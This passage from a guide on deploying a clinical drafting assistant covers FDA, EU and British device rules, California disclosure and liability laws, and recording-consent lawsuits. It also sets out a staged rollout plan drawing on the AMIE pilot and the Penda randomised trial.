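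A chatbot that advises patients directly also meets the definition of a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. It is less clear whether FDA would enforce the rules. Other policies exempt some low-risk patient software from enforcement, but Covington found nothing new in the January guidance about health chatbots or symptom checkers. For patient software, the guidance also cites a policy on clinical evaluation that FDA had withdrawn on January 7. FDA also planned to revise its policy on medical apps by the end of September 2026, so a deployer should check for a new version. State regulators may act separately. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls a complaint filed in May by Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine the first of its kind.

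### Can a clinician review the basis of a language model's answer?

Three of these cases depend on the fourth criterion, and FDA hasn't explained how a language model could meet it. Covington observes that the January guidance doesn't address AI, although the agency announced it as an AI measure.

The case against rests on how these models work. FDA wants professionals to know what data the developer relied on and whether it represents their patients, but FDA accepts in a paper on generative AI devices that developers typically cannot know everything in such large training datasets. Clinicians also cannot see which facts drove an answer. They can ask the model for an explanation, but the model produces it in the same way as the answer, so it may not match how the model reached its advice. On this view, a language model has the same fault as the mammogram tool FDA describes.

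Defenders reply that the statute refers to the basis of a recommendation and doesn't require anyone to trace the computation. A doctor checks a colleague's advice against the guideline and the patient's chart without knowing how the colleague's brain produced it. FDA says that even complex or proprietary software can describe its basis in plain language, and it allows alternative methods. A tool that places the relevant guideline passage beside the relevant chart entries would give the clinician a basis to review.

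The defenders are right about the wording, but their argument covers only some answers. A nurse can check a draft's statement that a blood-pressure tablet can cause dizziness against the drug label, but can't tell from the sources on the screen that the draft failed to ask about falls. FDA's recommendation to show missing inputs helps with this, and the clinics' planned list of what the model did not receive would follow it. A free-form answer from the model's training, with no sources, probably can't meet the criterion.

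The legal test is also easier to meet than the practical one, because it depends on whether the maker intends the software to enable independent review, not on whether clinicians review well. A tool that shows its sources could therefore satisfy FDA and still mislead its users, as CORA sometimes did in the skin study.

### European device law and the AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for data. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death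 or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale.

The European column below applies these rules to the same five cases. No authority has ruled on these cases, and the maker's exact claims could change the result.

| Case | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted portal reply | Appointments: not a device. Side effects: uncertain | Appointments: not a device. Side effects: probably a device if the maker intends treatment advice |
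| Note summary | Usually not a device | Depends on whether it only records or also interprets |
| Diagnostic-error checker | Partly exempt, partly a device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Urgent sepsis warning | Device | Device, class IIb or III |
| Patient chatbot | Device, with unclear enforcement | Device if it gives individual medical advice, class IIa or higher |

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as most decision support does. Emergency triage systems are high-risk under a separate list.

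Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The maker builds the measures for this into the product or specifies those that the deployer must put in place.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's part. A hospital or clinic must:

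- follow the maker's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 26 doesn't explicitly require time for review, though "support" could include it. A clinic could therefore assign oversight to a trained nurse with full authority, give her twice as much work as she can review, and still claim to have met the duty.

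Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider and takes on the maker's duties. This could happen to a European clinic that instructs a general writing assistant to recommend treatments.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force on July 27. The Omnibus postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the separate list that includes emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed a revision of device law that would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Deployers should check the outcome before they spend money on compliance. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so using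 an unassessed device is not allowed during the delay.

### The British position

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claim for it. A model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be a device.

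In its 2025 guidance on ambient documentation, NHS England goes further than the FDA does on summaries: it treats tools that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices and expects at least class I registration, the lowest level. A national commission that the MHRA set up in September 2025 was due in 2026 to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. British deployers should look for those recommendations and meanwhile ask vendors for both proof of registration and the safety case that the English standards require.

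### What clearance and exemption mean for safety

FDA requires makers to show reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, with more rigorous testing for higher-risk devices. For many moderate-risk products, the maker does this by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance gives a deployer a defined use and evidence that someone outside the company has examined. It does not cover other uses or show how the clinics' nurses will use the device when they are busy. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* calls for repeated monitoring of performance at each site.

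An exemption is not evidence that a tool is safe. The four criteria concern a tool's inputs, purpose, users and explanations, and set no maximum error rate. Two drafting tools could have the same legal status even if 1 in 1,000 drafts from one were harmful and 1 in 20 from the other (invented rates). A vendor that describes its product as exempt is saying that FDA has not reviewed it, which gives clinics more reason to run their own acceptance test.

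Buyers should also question any claim that a language-model assistant is "FDA-cleared". MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The vendor should produce the clearance document and identify the function it covers, which may be an older image-analysis feature sold in the same package.

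## Review by counsel and compliance staff

Even if device law doesn't cover the drafting tool, the twelve clinics have to follow the laws on privacy, discrimination, disclosure and professional licensing, and they need to know who would be liable if a reply harmed someone. Counsel works out what the law requires. Compliance staff turn those requirements into checks and confirm that people carry them out. From here, the example assumes that the invented group is in California, which has passed several laws on clinical AI.

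### When to bring them in

Counsel should review the project when the committee drafts the intended-use statement, and again before signing and after the rehearsal. By the time the contract is ready to sign, the vendor has already built the approval screen and the clinics have planned their staffing around it. Legal problems are easiest to fix at the drafting stage. For example, changing "staff may approve drafts" to "registered nurses may approve drafts" takes a minute then, and it changes what California law requires the clinics to tell patients.

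The clinical team should supply the intended-use statement, the hazard log, the test results, the rehearsal timings and a diagram showing every company that receives patient data. It should also let counsel watch a nurse handle test messages, because the software may let her approve ten drafts at once even if the written policy requires her to review each one.

### Patient data

Counsel can start by tracing where the dizzy patient's message goes. In the United States, the privacy and security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply. Under 45 CFR 164.502(e) and 164.504(e), a clinic may let a vendor handle identifiable patient information on its behalf only under a business associate agreement. This contract limits what the vendor may do with the information, requires safeguards and breach reports, and binds subcontractors to the same restrictions.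 If the vendor sends the message to a model developer's servers, the developer needs such an agreement with the vendor. A nurse who pastes the message into a public chatbot usually sends it to a company that has no such agreement with the clinic or its vendor.

Counsel should also check whether the agreement lets the vendor de-identify patient data and keep it. The vendor needs this permission to de-identify the data, but HIPAA no longer applies once the data is properly de-identified, so the vendor could then train models on it. The clinics' contractual ban on training should therefore mention de-identified data explicitly.

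In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the one for care by professionals bound by secrecy. The deployer also needs a legal basis under Article 6, a contract with the vendor under Article 28 and, for large-scale use of health data, an impact assessment under Article 35. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. European regulators advise that a token human check doesn't exempt a decision from that article, so approving drafts unread could create a privacy problem as well as a clinical one.

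### Consent to recording

The clinics' assistant reads text, but a deployer that buys a tool for visit notes will also record conversations. HIPAA has no specific patient-notice rule for these tools, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. Federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, but California requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation. Some states have added rules for visits. Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording, and Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note.

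Patients have filed at least five proposed or related suits over recordings of their visits. The complaint against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego alleges that Sharp recorded visits without telling patients and that their charts falsely stated they had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Holland & Knight (2026) list a second California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with similar claims. The Sharp complaint cites damages of $5,000 per violation, according to a newspaper report carried by ArcaMax. If a court counted each visit as one violation, damages for 10,000 recorded visits would be $50 million.

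The other three cases add questions about the vendor:

- Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in April 2026, and TechTarget reports that they rely on California's all-party consent rule.
- Allegheny Health Network allegedly told patients about the tool but not that the vendor would receive their conversations and might keep them for commercial purposes, according to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*. Ferrarin (2026), in *Highmark Health Network Hit With Suit Over AI Recording Use*, places that case in Pennsylvania state court.
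- A mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital on November 20, 2026. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* reports her claim that the vendor used children's visits to improve its models. The hospital's response is due on December 14, according to K99.1FM's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026).

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the five. The closest guidance comes from a case about Otter, a general meeting notetaker. National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the main wiretap claims. Otter argued that it was only the meeting host's recording tool. The judge held that it was a third-party eavesdropper because it allegedly kept the conversations and trained its own models on them. Otter could still win, since a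 judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage. But the ruling gives a hospital a strong reason to forbid training in the contract, because a vendor that only transcribes and returns the recording has a better defence.

AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge denied a patient access to an ambient AI recording, which the judge compared to handwritten notes. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

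In a usable consent process, the clinician tells the patient what the tool records, who receives it and what they may do with it, and the patient can decline without losing the appointment. Clinicians need this information themselves before they can explain it. The Los Angeles Times article *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026) reports that two Kaiser Permanente clinicians told American Community Media they had asked how the company handled recordings and hadn't received answers. The note template should also leave the consent line blank until the clinician has asked for consent, because a prefilled line would produce the kind of false record that the Sharp patients allege.

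Text tools carry some wiretap risk too. *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking* (Grande, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let wiretap claims proceed against Veradigm, a health-technology company accused of passing portal visitors' information to Google. That case concerns tracking software, but the twelve clinics' messages also pass through a vendor. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that California lawmakers considered bills on Invasion of Privacy Act claims in 2026, so counsel should check the current text.

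### Discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including most clinics that take Medicare or Medicaid. Its rule on patient care decision support tools, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, prohibits clinics from discriminating through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Clinics must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring those characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These identification and mitigation duties took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. An August 2026 copy of the regulations, Lexaris' *45 CFR Part 92*, still lists the section.

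The regulation defines these tools as any that support clinical decision-making, so the definition probably covers drafts about side effects but not drafts about appointments. The identification step was written with risk scores in mind, whose inputs a buyer can read in a list. The chart given to a language model nearly always contains the patient's age and sex, so the clinics should assume that the duty applies and go straight to testing.

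Counsel and compliance staff could take 60 old messages about side effects and run each one through the assistant twice, changing only the patient's sex. Suppose the draft replies include a question about falls for 50 of the men's versions and 38 of the women's (invented figures). Clinicians would then have to decide whether there is a medical reason for the difference. Unequal drafts aren't always discriminatory, since an older patient's dizziness may deserve more urgent advice than a younger one's, but it would be hard to justify asking women about falls less often.

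California will add its own duties on January 1, 2027. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that SB 503 requires developers and deployers to look for foreseeable bias in clinical decision support and take reasonable steps to reduce it. Developers must also give deployers documents on training data, demographic representativeness, performance and recommended monitoring. These documents will cover some of the information that federal rules will stop requiring four days earlier. The clinics should request them even if the vendor argues that its tool isn't decision support.

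### Telling patients that AI wrote the reply

California's AB 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), has applied since January 2025 to messages that generative AI produces about a patient's health. Each message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. In a letter or email, the disclaimer must come at the beginning. Messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" are exempt, as are messages about administrative matters such as appointments or billing.

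The same draft can therefore need a disclaimer or not, depending on how the clinics have arranged the review.

| What happens to the draft | Disclaimer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A registered nurse reads and approves a reply about dizziness | No | A licensed provider reviewed it |
| The nurse approves the same reply without opening it | Yes | Nobody read it |
| A medical assistant reads and approves a reply about a blood test | Yes | California doesn't license medical assistants |
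| The software sends the reply and a nurse audits a sample the next day | Yes | The review came too late |
| A receptionist approves a reply about an appointment time | No | The message is administrative |

The statute doesn't explicitly require review before sending, but JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* interprets it that way. A patient also gains little from a review after she has acted on the message.

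The statute does not define "read and reviewed", and no court appears to have interpreted it. A 150-word draft takes most people more than half a minute to read. If the log shows that a nurse approved side-effect replies three seconds after opening them, the clinics would have trouble claiming the exemption. The approve button should stay inactive until the nurse has opened both the patient's message and the draft. This won't prove that she read them, but it prevents her from approving a draft she hasn't opened.

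The clinics could also disclose voluntarily, as the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance favours. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) shows that a June 2024 version of AB 3030 contemplated a label for messages that AI had generated and a human had reviewed. The clinics could write a similar label: "Software helped draft this reply, and a nurse checked it before sending." This is useful to patients as long as it's true, but if nurses approve drafts without reading them, the clinics would be making a false statement up to 400 times a day.

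### AI that acts as a licensed professional

Another California law, AB 489, bars AI products from using titles, letters or phrases that imply that the product is licensed or that a licensed person is providing the care. The clinics therefore shouldn't put a nurse's name and "RN" under a draft until she has approved it.

AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional can still use independent judgement when decision support informs care. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that clinics also may not let AI perform clinical functions independently or let it instruct unlicensed staff in performing them. If a receptionist followed an AI draft's advice on whether a patient should stop a drug, the AI would be instructing unlicensed staff, even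 if she added a disclaimer. Reminders and other communications that involve no professional judgement are exempt.

Hospitals objected to an earlier version that would have made them ensure clinicians didn't rely solely on the software. In a floor alert, the California Hospital Association called this an "accountability mismatch", because only the clinician can exercise judgement. Lawmakers changed the duty to protecting clinicians' ability to exercise judgement, and the association became neutral. The final wording covers what the deployer can control. A clinic can't ensure that a nurse uses her judgement, but it decides how many drafts she gets in an hour and whether she may discard them. A regulator could reasonably ask about both, though none has yet had the opportunity.

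State laws on AI in therapy are stricter and differ widely. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that Nevada bans AI mental health chatbots and generally limits therapists to administrative uses of AI. Colorado and Maine allow AI to suggest treatment plans that a clinician reviews and approves. Illinois is similar but forbids therapists to use AI to detect emotions, even if a clinician reviews the output. Utah permits mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI. California's governor vetoed SB 903, which would have restricted AI therapy, and the bill's author plans to reintroduce it. The twelve clinics already exclude messages about self-harm. Counsel should ask them to exclude replies that offer counselling too, but questions about an antidepressant's side effects could stay in.

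### Who is liable when a reply does harm

To win a malpractice claim, a patient has to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the professional standard and injured her as a result. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances, and an AI assistant's advice doesn't automatically change it.

Suppose the draft tells the dizzy patient that her symptoms are nothing to worry about, a nurse approves it, and the patient falls and breaks her hip. If a competent nurse would have asked about falls, saying that the software wrote the draft is a poor defence. Suppose instead that the draft advises a call that day and the nurse deletes the sentence. She is liable only if deleting it was careless, but a jury will see from the log that she had the right advice in front of her.

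Liability is harder to assess when an AI assistant gives unusual advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that existing law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, since a doctor who departs from it takes the legal risk even when the AI is right. That incentive may weaken or reverse as assistants become common, because ignoring them could start to look careless. No reported decision appears to settle how negligence law treats a clinician who followed or rejected a language model's advice.

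Two experiments suggest how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care looked more reasonable than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not make doctors look similarly more reasonable. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) presented a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had caught the bleed, compared with about 56% if there was no AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the effect in that scenario. Participants in both experiments read short summaries individually, without lawyers or deliberation, but the false-alarm finding is a good reason to keep the assistant's measured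 error rates on file.

The deployer can be liable in two ways. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. Many states also recognise claims against a hospital for its own failures, such as unsafe equipment, poor supervision or inadequate policies, though states differ on whether such claims extend to a group of clinics. The clinics' own documents could support a claim of this second kind. If their rehearsal showed that nurses missed most planted errors and they launched without changes, a patient's lawyer would want to use that result as evidence. Counsel should advise on which safety records have legal protection, but leaving the hazard out of the log would be worse for patients and little better for the clinics in court.

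A plaintiff suing the vendor may allege a defective product or careless design. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product for this purpose. In California, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code 1714.46, as set out in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of AB 2575). The vendor can still argue that the nurse should have caught the mistake.

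California's AB 2575 would have stopped developers and deployers from claiming that a clinician's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the chain of responsibility, according to Holland & Knight. It would also have banned retaliation against staff for relying on the software or refusing to. The clinician's duty of care would have remained intact, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). A coalition including hospitals and physicians argued, in a letter published by the California Hospital Association, that workers could override the software without supervision and harm patients. The governor vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, objecting to its standard of proof and to asking the labour commissioner to judge clinical care.

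The veto leaves the reviewer in an awkward position. Azra Bihorac argues in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the law keeps judgement with clinicians, but the proposed protections for those who disagree with an algorithm did not pass. The clinics can provide some of this protection by promising in writing not to discipline nurses who discard drafts in good faith. They should also ask their malpractice insurer to confirm that it covers AI-drafted replies.

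The European Union treats the vendor more strictly. Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI supplied as an online service. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It may also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The manufacturer is also liable for later updates under its control.

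Under Article 13 of the directive, another person's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. A European vendor therefore couldn't avoid paying the patient by blaming the nurse, though it could seek a contribution from the clinic afterwards. Careless treatment remains a matter for national law, not the directive. A clinic that substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control can itself count as the manufacturer, so counsel should know who is allowed to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

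### The decision record

Counsel's advice is of most use when it ends in a short document that the clinical owner can act on. This one is invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved with conditions on January 11, 2027. Expires on July 9, 2027 |
| Approved use | Intended-use statement, version 3, with product version 5.2 |
| Disclosure | No AB 3030 disclaimer, because a nurse or doctor reads every clinical reply before it goes out |
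| Conditions | The approve button stays inactive until the reviewer opens the message and draft; no bulk approval; unlicensed staff can't approve; no training on patient data, including de-identified data |
| Open risks | Device status of side-effect replies is uncertain; no court has defined "read and reviewed"; the vendor may blame the reviewer for missed errors |
| Owner | The clinical owner for the use, the compliance officer for the conditions |
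| Reopen the review if | The model, instructions or chart selection changes; the clinics add a message type, language or group of users; a reply contributes to serious harm; more than 5% of side-effect drafts in a month are approved within 15 seconds; a relevant law or ruling changes |

Adding a language belongs on that list because Section 1557 rules require a qualified human translator to check machine translation when accuracy is essential. A nurse who doesn't read Spanish couldn't meet that requirement or usefully review the reply.

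A weaker approval would be a form with three boxes ticked, for a signed agreement, a policy on file and human review in place. All three could be accurate even if the clinics broke the law every day. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, one of the two Kaiser clinicians in the Los Angeles Times article, is a social worker and union negotiator. She told American Community Media that when she asked about safeguards for the recording tool, managers answered, "We are compliant. That's it." This is her account of the meetings, but such an answer gives a clinician nothing to check or to tell a patient.

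Suppose the compliance officer at the twelve clinics spends an hour beside a nurse during the rehearsal. She sees the nurse select eight drafts and approve them together, using a shortcut that is in neither the policy nor the contract. In live use, eight patients would have received messages that no one had read before sending and that carried no disclaimer. The officer should visit on a Monday afternoon, when the queue is longest and nurses are most tempted to use the shortcut, and early enough for the vendor to remove the shortcut before launch.

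## Introducing the assistant in stages

The twelve clinics now have an approved product and an approved use, but no patient has received a drafted reply. Introducing the assistant in stages exposes few patients while the clinics know least about how it works in practice. If they switched it on for everyone on the same day, any fault would reach all twelve clinics at once, and there would be no patients without the assistant left for comparison.

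The plan below is invented. A "stop" means that the person on duty switches the drafts off until the committee has found the cause.

| Stage | Question | Enter when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: all eligible messages for two weeks, with the drafts hidden from staff | Does the product work on live messages and charts? | The product has passed the acceptance test and the privacy agreements are in force | The software attaches a wrong chart even once, or graders find a severe error or more than one harmful draft in a random 300 |
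| Supervised pilot: two clinics for four weeks, with a second nurse reading each reply before it goes | Do nurses send safe replies when they work from drafts? | Silent running ended without an open fault, and reviewers caught at least 60% of planted errors in the rehearsal | The second nurse holds back a reply that could have caused serious harm, or messages miss the four-hour limit on two days in a week |
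| Controlled comparison: 24 nurses across all clinics for nine weeks, half of them with drafts | How do patients and staff fare compared with ordinary replies? | Two weeks have passed without a stop, and at least half of side-effect replies start from a draft | A drafted reply contributes to serious harm, or an outside clinician who sees the interim figures finds clearly more urgent visits with drafts |
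| Wider use: the other 12 nurses, three clinics a week | Does the result hold without the extra attention? | The comparison has ruled out a large rise in repeat contacts, and drafts save staff time | Any earlier stop rule applies, or a clinic misses the reply limit for a week |

The stages take 19 weeks. If they start on January 11, about six weeks remain for grading, pauses and repeats before the approval expires on July 9.

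### Silent running

Silent running uses this week's messages and the live connection to the record, whereas the acceptance test used last year's messages and a prepared copy of the charts. The assistant therefore has to handle telephone notes that arrive late and 60 patients writing before nine on a Monday. Penda's tool slowed down under many simultaneous requests only after launch, and two weeks of silent running would probably have exposed the problem earlier.

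The nurses' own replies make a fair comparison because the nurses wrote them without seeing a draft. If graders find no harmful drafts in a random sample of 300, and the acceptance test also found none with the same version, the clinics have 600 drafts with no harmful ones. The upper bound on the rate of harmful drafts is then 3/600, or 0.5%, which would still mean two harmful drafts a day at full volume.

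Hiding the output also carries a risk. In Penda's earlier study, one patient died after the software had produced red warnings that the clinician could not see. During silent running, the clinics should therefore leave on only the phrase list that sends possible emergencies to the duty nurse. Someone should also grade the sample on the day the messages arrive, while there is still time to phone a patient whose reply missed something.

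Silent running reveals nothing about automation bias, since nobody can lean on a draft they haven't seen.

### A supervised pilot in Boston

The best-documented pilot of a patient-facing assistant ran at a primary-care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 adults typed their symptoms to Google's AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE took a history and then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. This went further than the g-AMIE version, which is not allowed to give patients individual advice. The doctor who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

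A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. Seven internists took turns, and they had instructions to break in if any of four things happened:

- someone seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or others;
- the chat caused the patient significant distress;
- the physician saw potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the physician stayed on the call to answer questions and correct any errors. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients and read all the data before continuing.

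No chat met a stop criterion. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the stop rate is about 3% (3/100), so 1,000 similar chats could still produce up to 30 stops. This bound assumes that all the chats used the same system, but the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters because the chats had become slow. Each model therefore had only about 50 chats without a stop, which gives a bound of 6% for each.

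The physicians still had work to do, even though they stopped no chats. Brodeur and colleagues list three remarks by supervisors: a question about symptoms to rule out an emergency, an explanation of when to seek emergency care, and a correction of AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The count is higher in the later *Lancet* report, which lists one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six" chats. Six of 98 is about 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Without a supervisor, those patients might have waited up to five days for a correction.

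TechTarget also reports that one patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility. A clinician noticed this, but it isn't listed among the stops. In their pilot, the clinics should therefore record every correction the second nurse makes and label only the serious ones "stops".

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%). The final diagnosis was among the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%. Three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnosis from the chart eight weeks later. But for 52 patients no test had confirmed it, so the internists relied on the judgement of the treating doctor. That doctor may have read AMIE's list before the visit, so the list could have influenced some of the diagnoses it was later compared with.

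The pilot revealed workflow problems that no benchmark would have found. Treating doctors returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them the doctor reported having no chance to read the transcript. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that doctors found the transcript helpful in 33 of the other 44 cases and thought it could have changed their approach in 25.

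### What the exclusions leave untested

The 3% bound applies to people like those who took part. The study left out pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint, anyone triage staff had judged to need emergency care, and patients whose record didn't list English as their main language. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer because the supervisor had to share their screen. They were also younger than the clinic's urgent-care patients overall. About half of the participants were under 50, while people over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent-care visits during the study.

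The exclusion of emergencies matters most because no participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether AMIE recognises a patient who does. Participants also knew that a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from arguing with the chatbot or testing it with things they had read online.

Exclusions also miss some cases. Two of the 114 people who started a session had an excluded concern, one about pregnancy and one about mental health, because the reason on the appointment differed from what they wanted to talk about. The same problem arises with portal messages when a refill request ends with a question about a missed period. In the clinics' pilot, the second nurse should count how often the assistant drafts a reply to a message that should have been excluded.

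Alphabet also funded this study, which had no comparison group. A study of this design can support the title of Google's notice, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), only as a hypothesis. In a press release quoted by TechTarget, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said that AI tools must be shown to work "safely and acceptably" in real care before anyone evaluates their effect on workload. Pilots are meant to test that safety and acceptability. Google's next step is to compare visits with and without the chatbot across the United States, according to Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*.

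The twelve clinics can use the same pause. Their two pilot clinics would handle about 66 messages a day, so after two days the committee could stop and read all 130 or so replies before continuing. A second reading of every reply, at two minutes each, would take 2 hours 12 minutes a day, which is manageable for four weeks but not permanently. Over the whole pilot, the two clinics would answer about 1,320 messages. If nurses used 15% of the drafts, only about 200 drafted replies would reach patients, and finding no errors among them would put an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate. The clinics should report the number of drafts sent, because discarded drafts don't show whether the review catches errors before replies reach patients.

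### The randomised trial in Nairobi

A pilot needs a comparison group to separate the effect of an assistant from what would have happened anyway. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports such a comparison for AI Consult, Penda's colour-coded warning tool.

The trial ran in 16 clinics from April 22 to July 16, 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool in one consultation could apply it in the next, even without the tool. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them after 3 and 14 days knew which group the clinician was in.

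The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each came from.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, and the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

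The records improved much more clearly. Experts rated 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the completeness of the note (1.68) and the treatment plan (1.71). All three intervals were well above 1.

Thirty-three patients were admitted to hospital or died during the trial, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not prove the tool is safe, since the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, which eases the concern about the extra three minutes in the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

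### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08), but the adjusted ratio favours the tool. This is probably because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, the group with more patients there looks worse in the raw comparison, regardless of the tool's effect.

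An invented case with two clinics shows how far this can go.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool in each clinic, but about a quarter higher in the combined totals. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic, so it deserves more weight than the combined totals.

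The result still doesn't deserve much weight. It is fragile because its direction changes with the analysis, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these aren't 14 separate confirmations.

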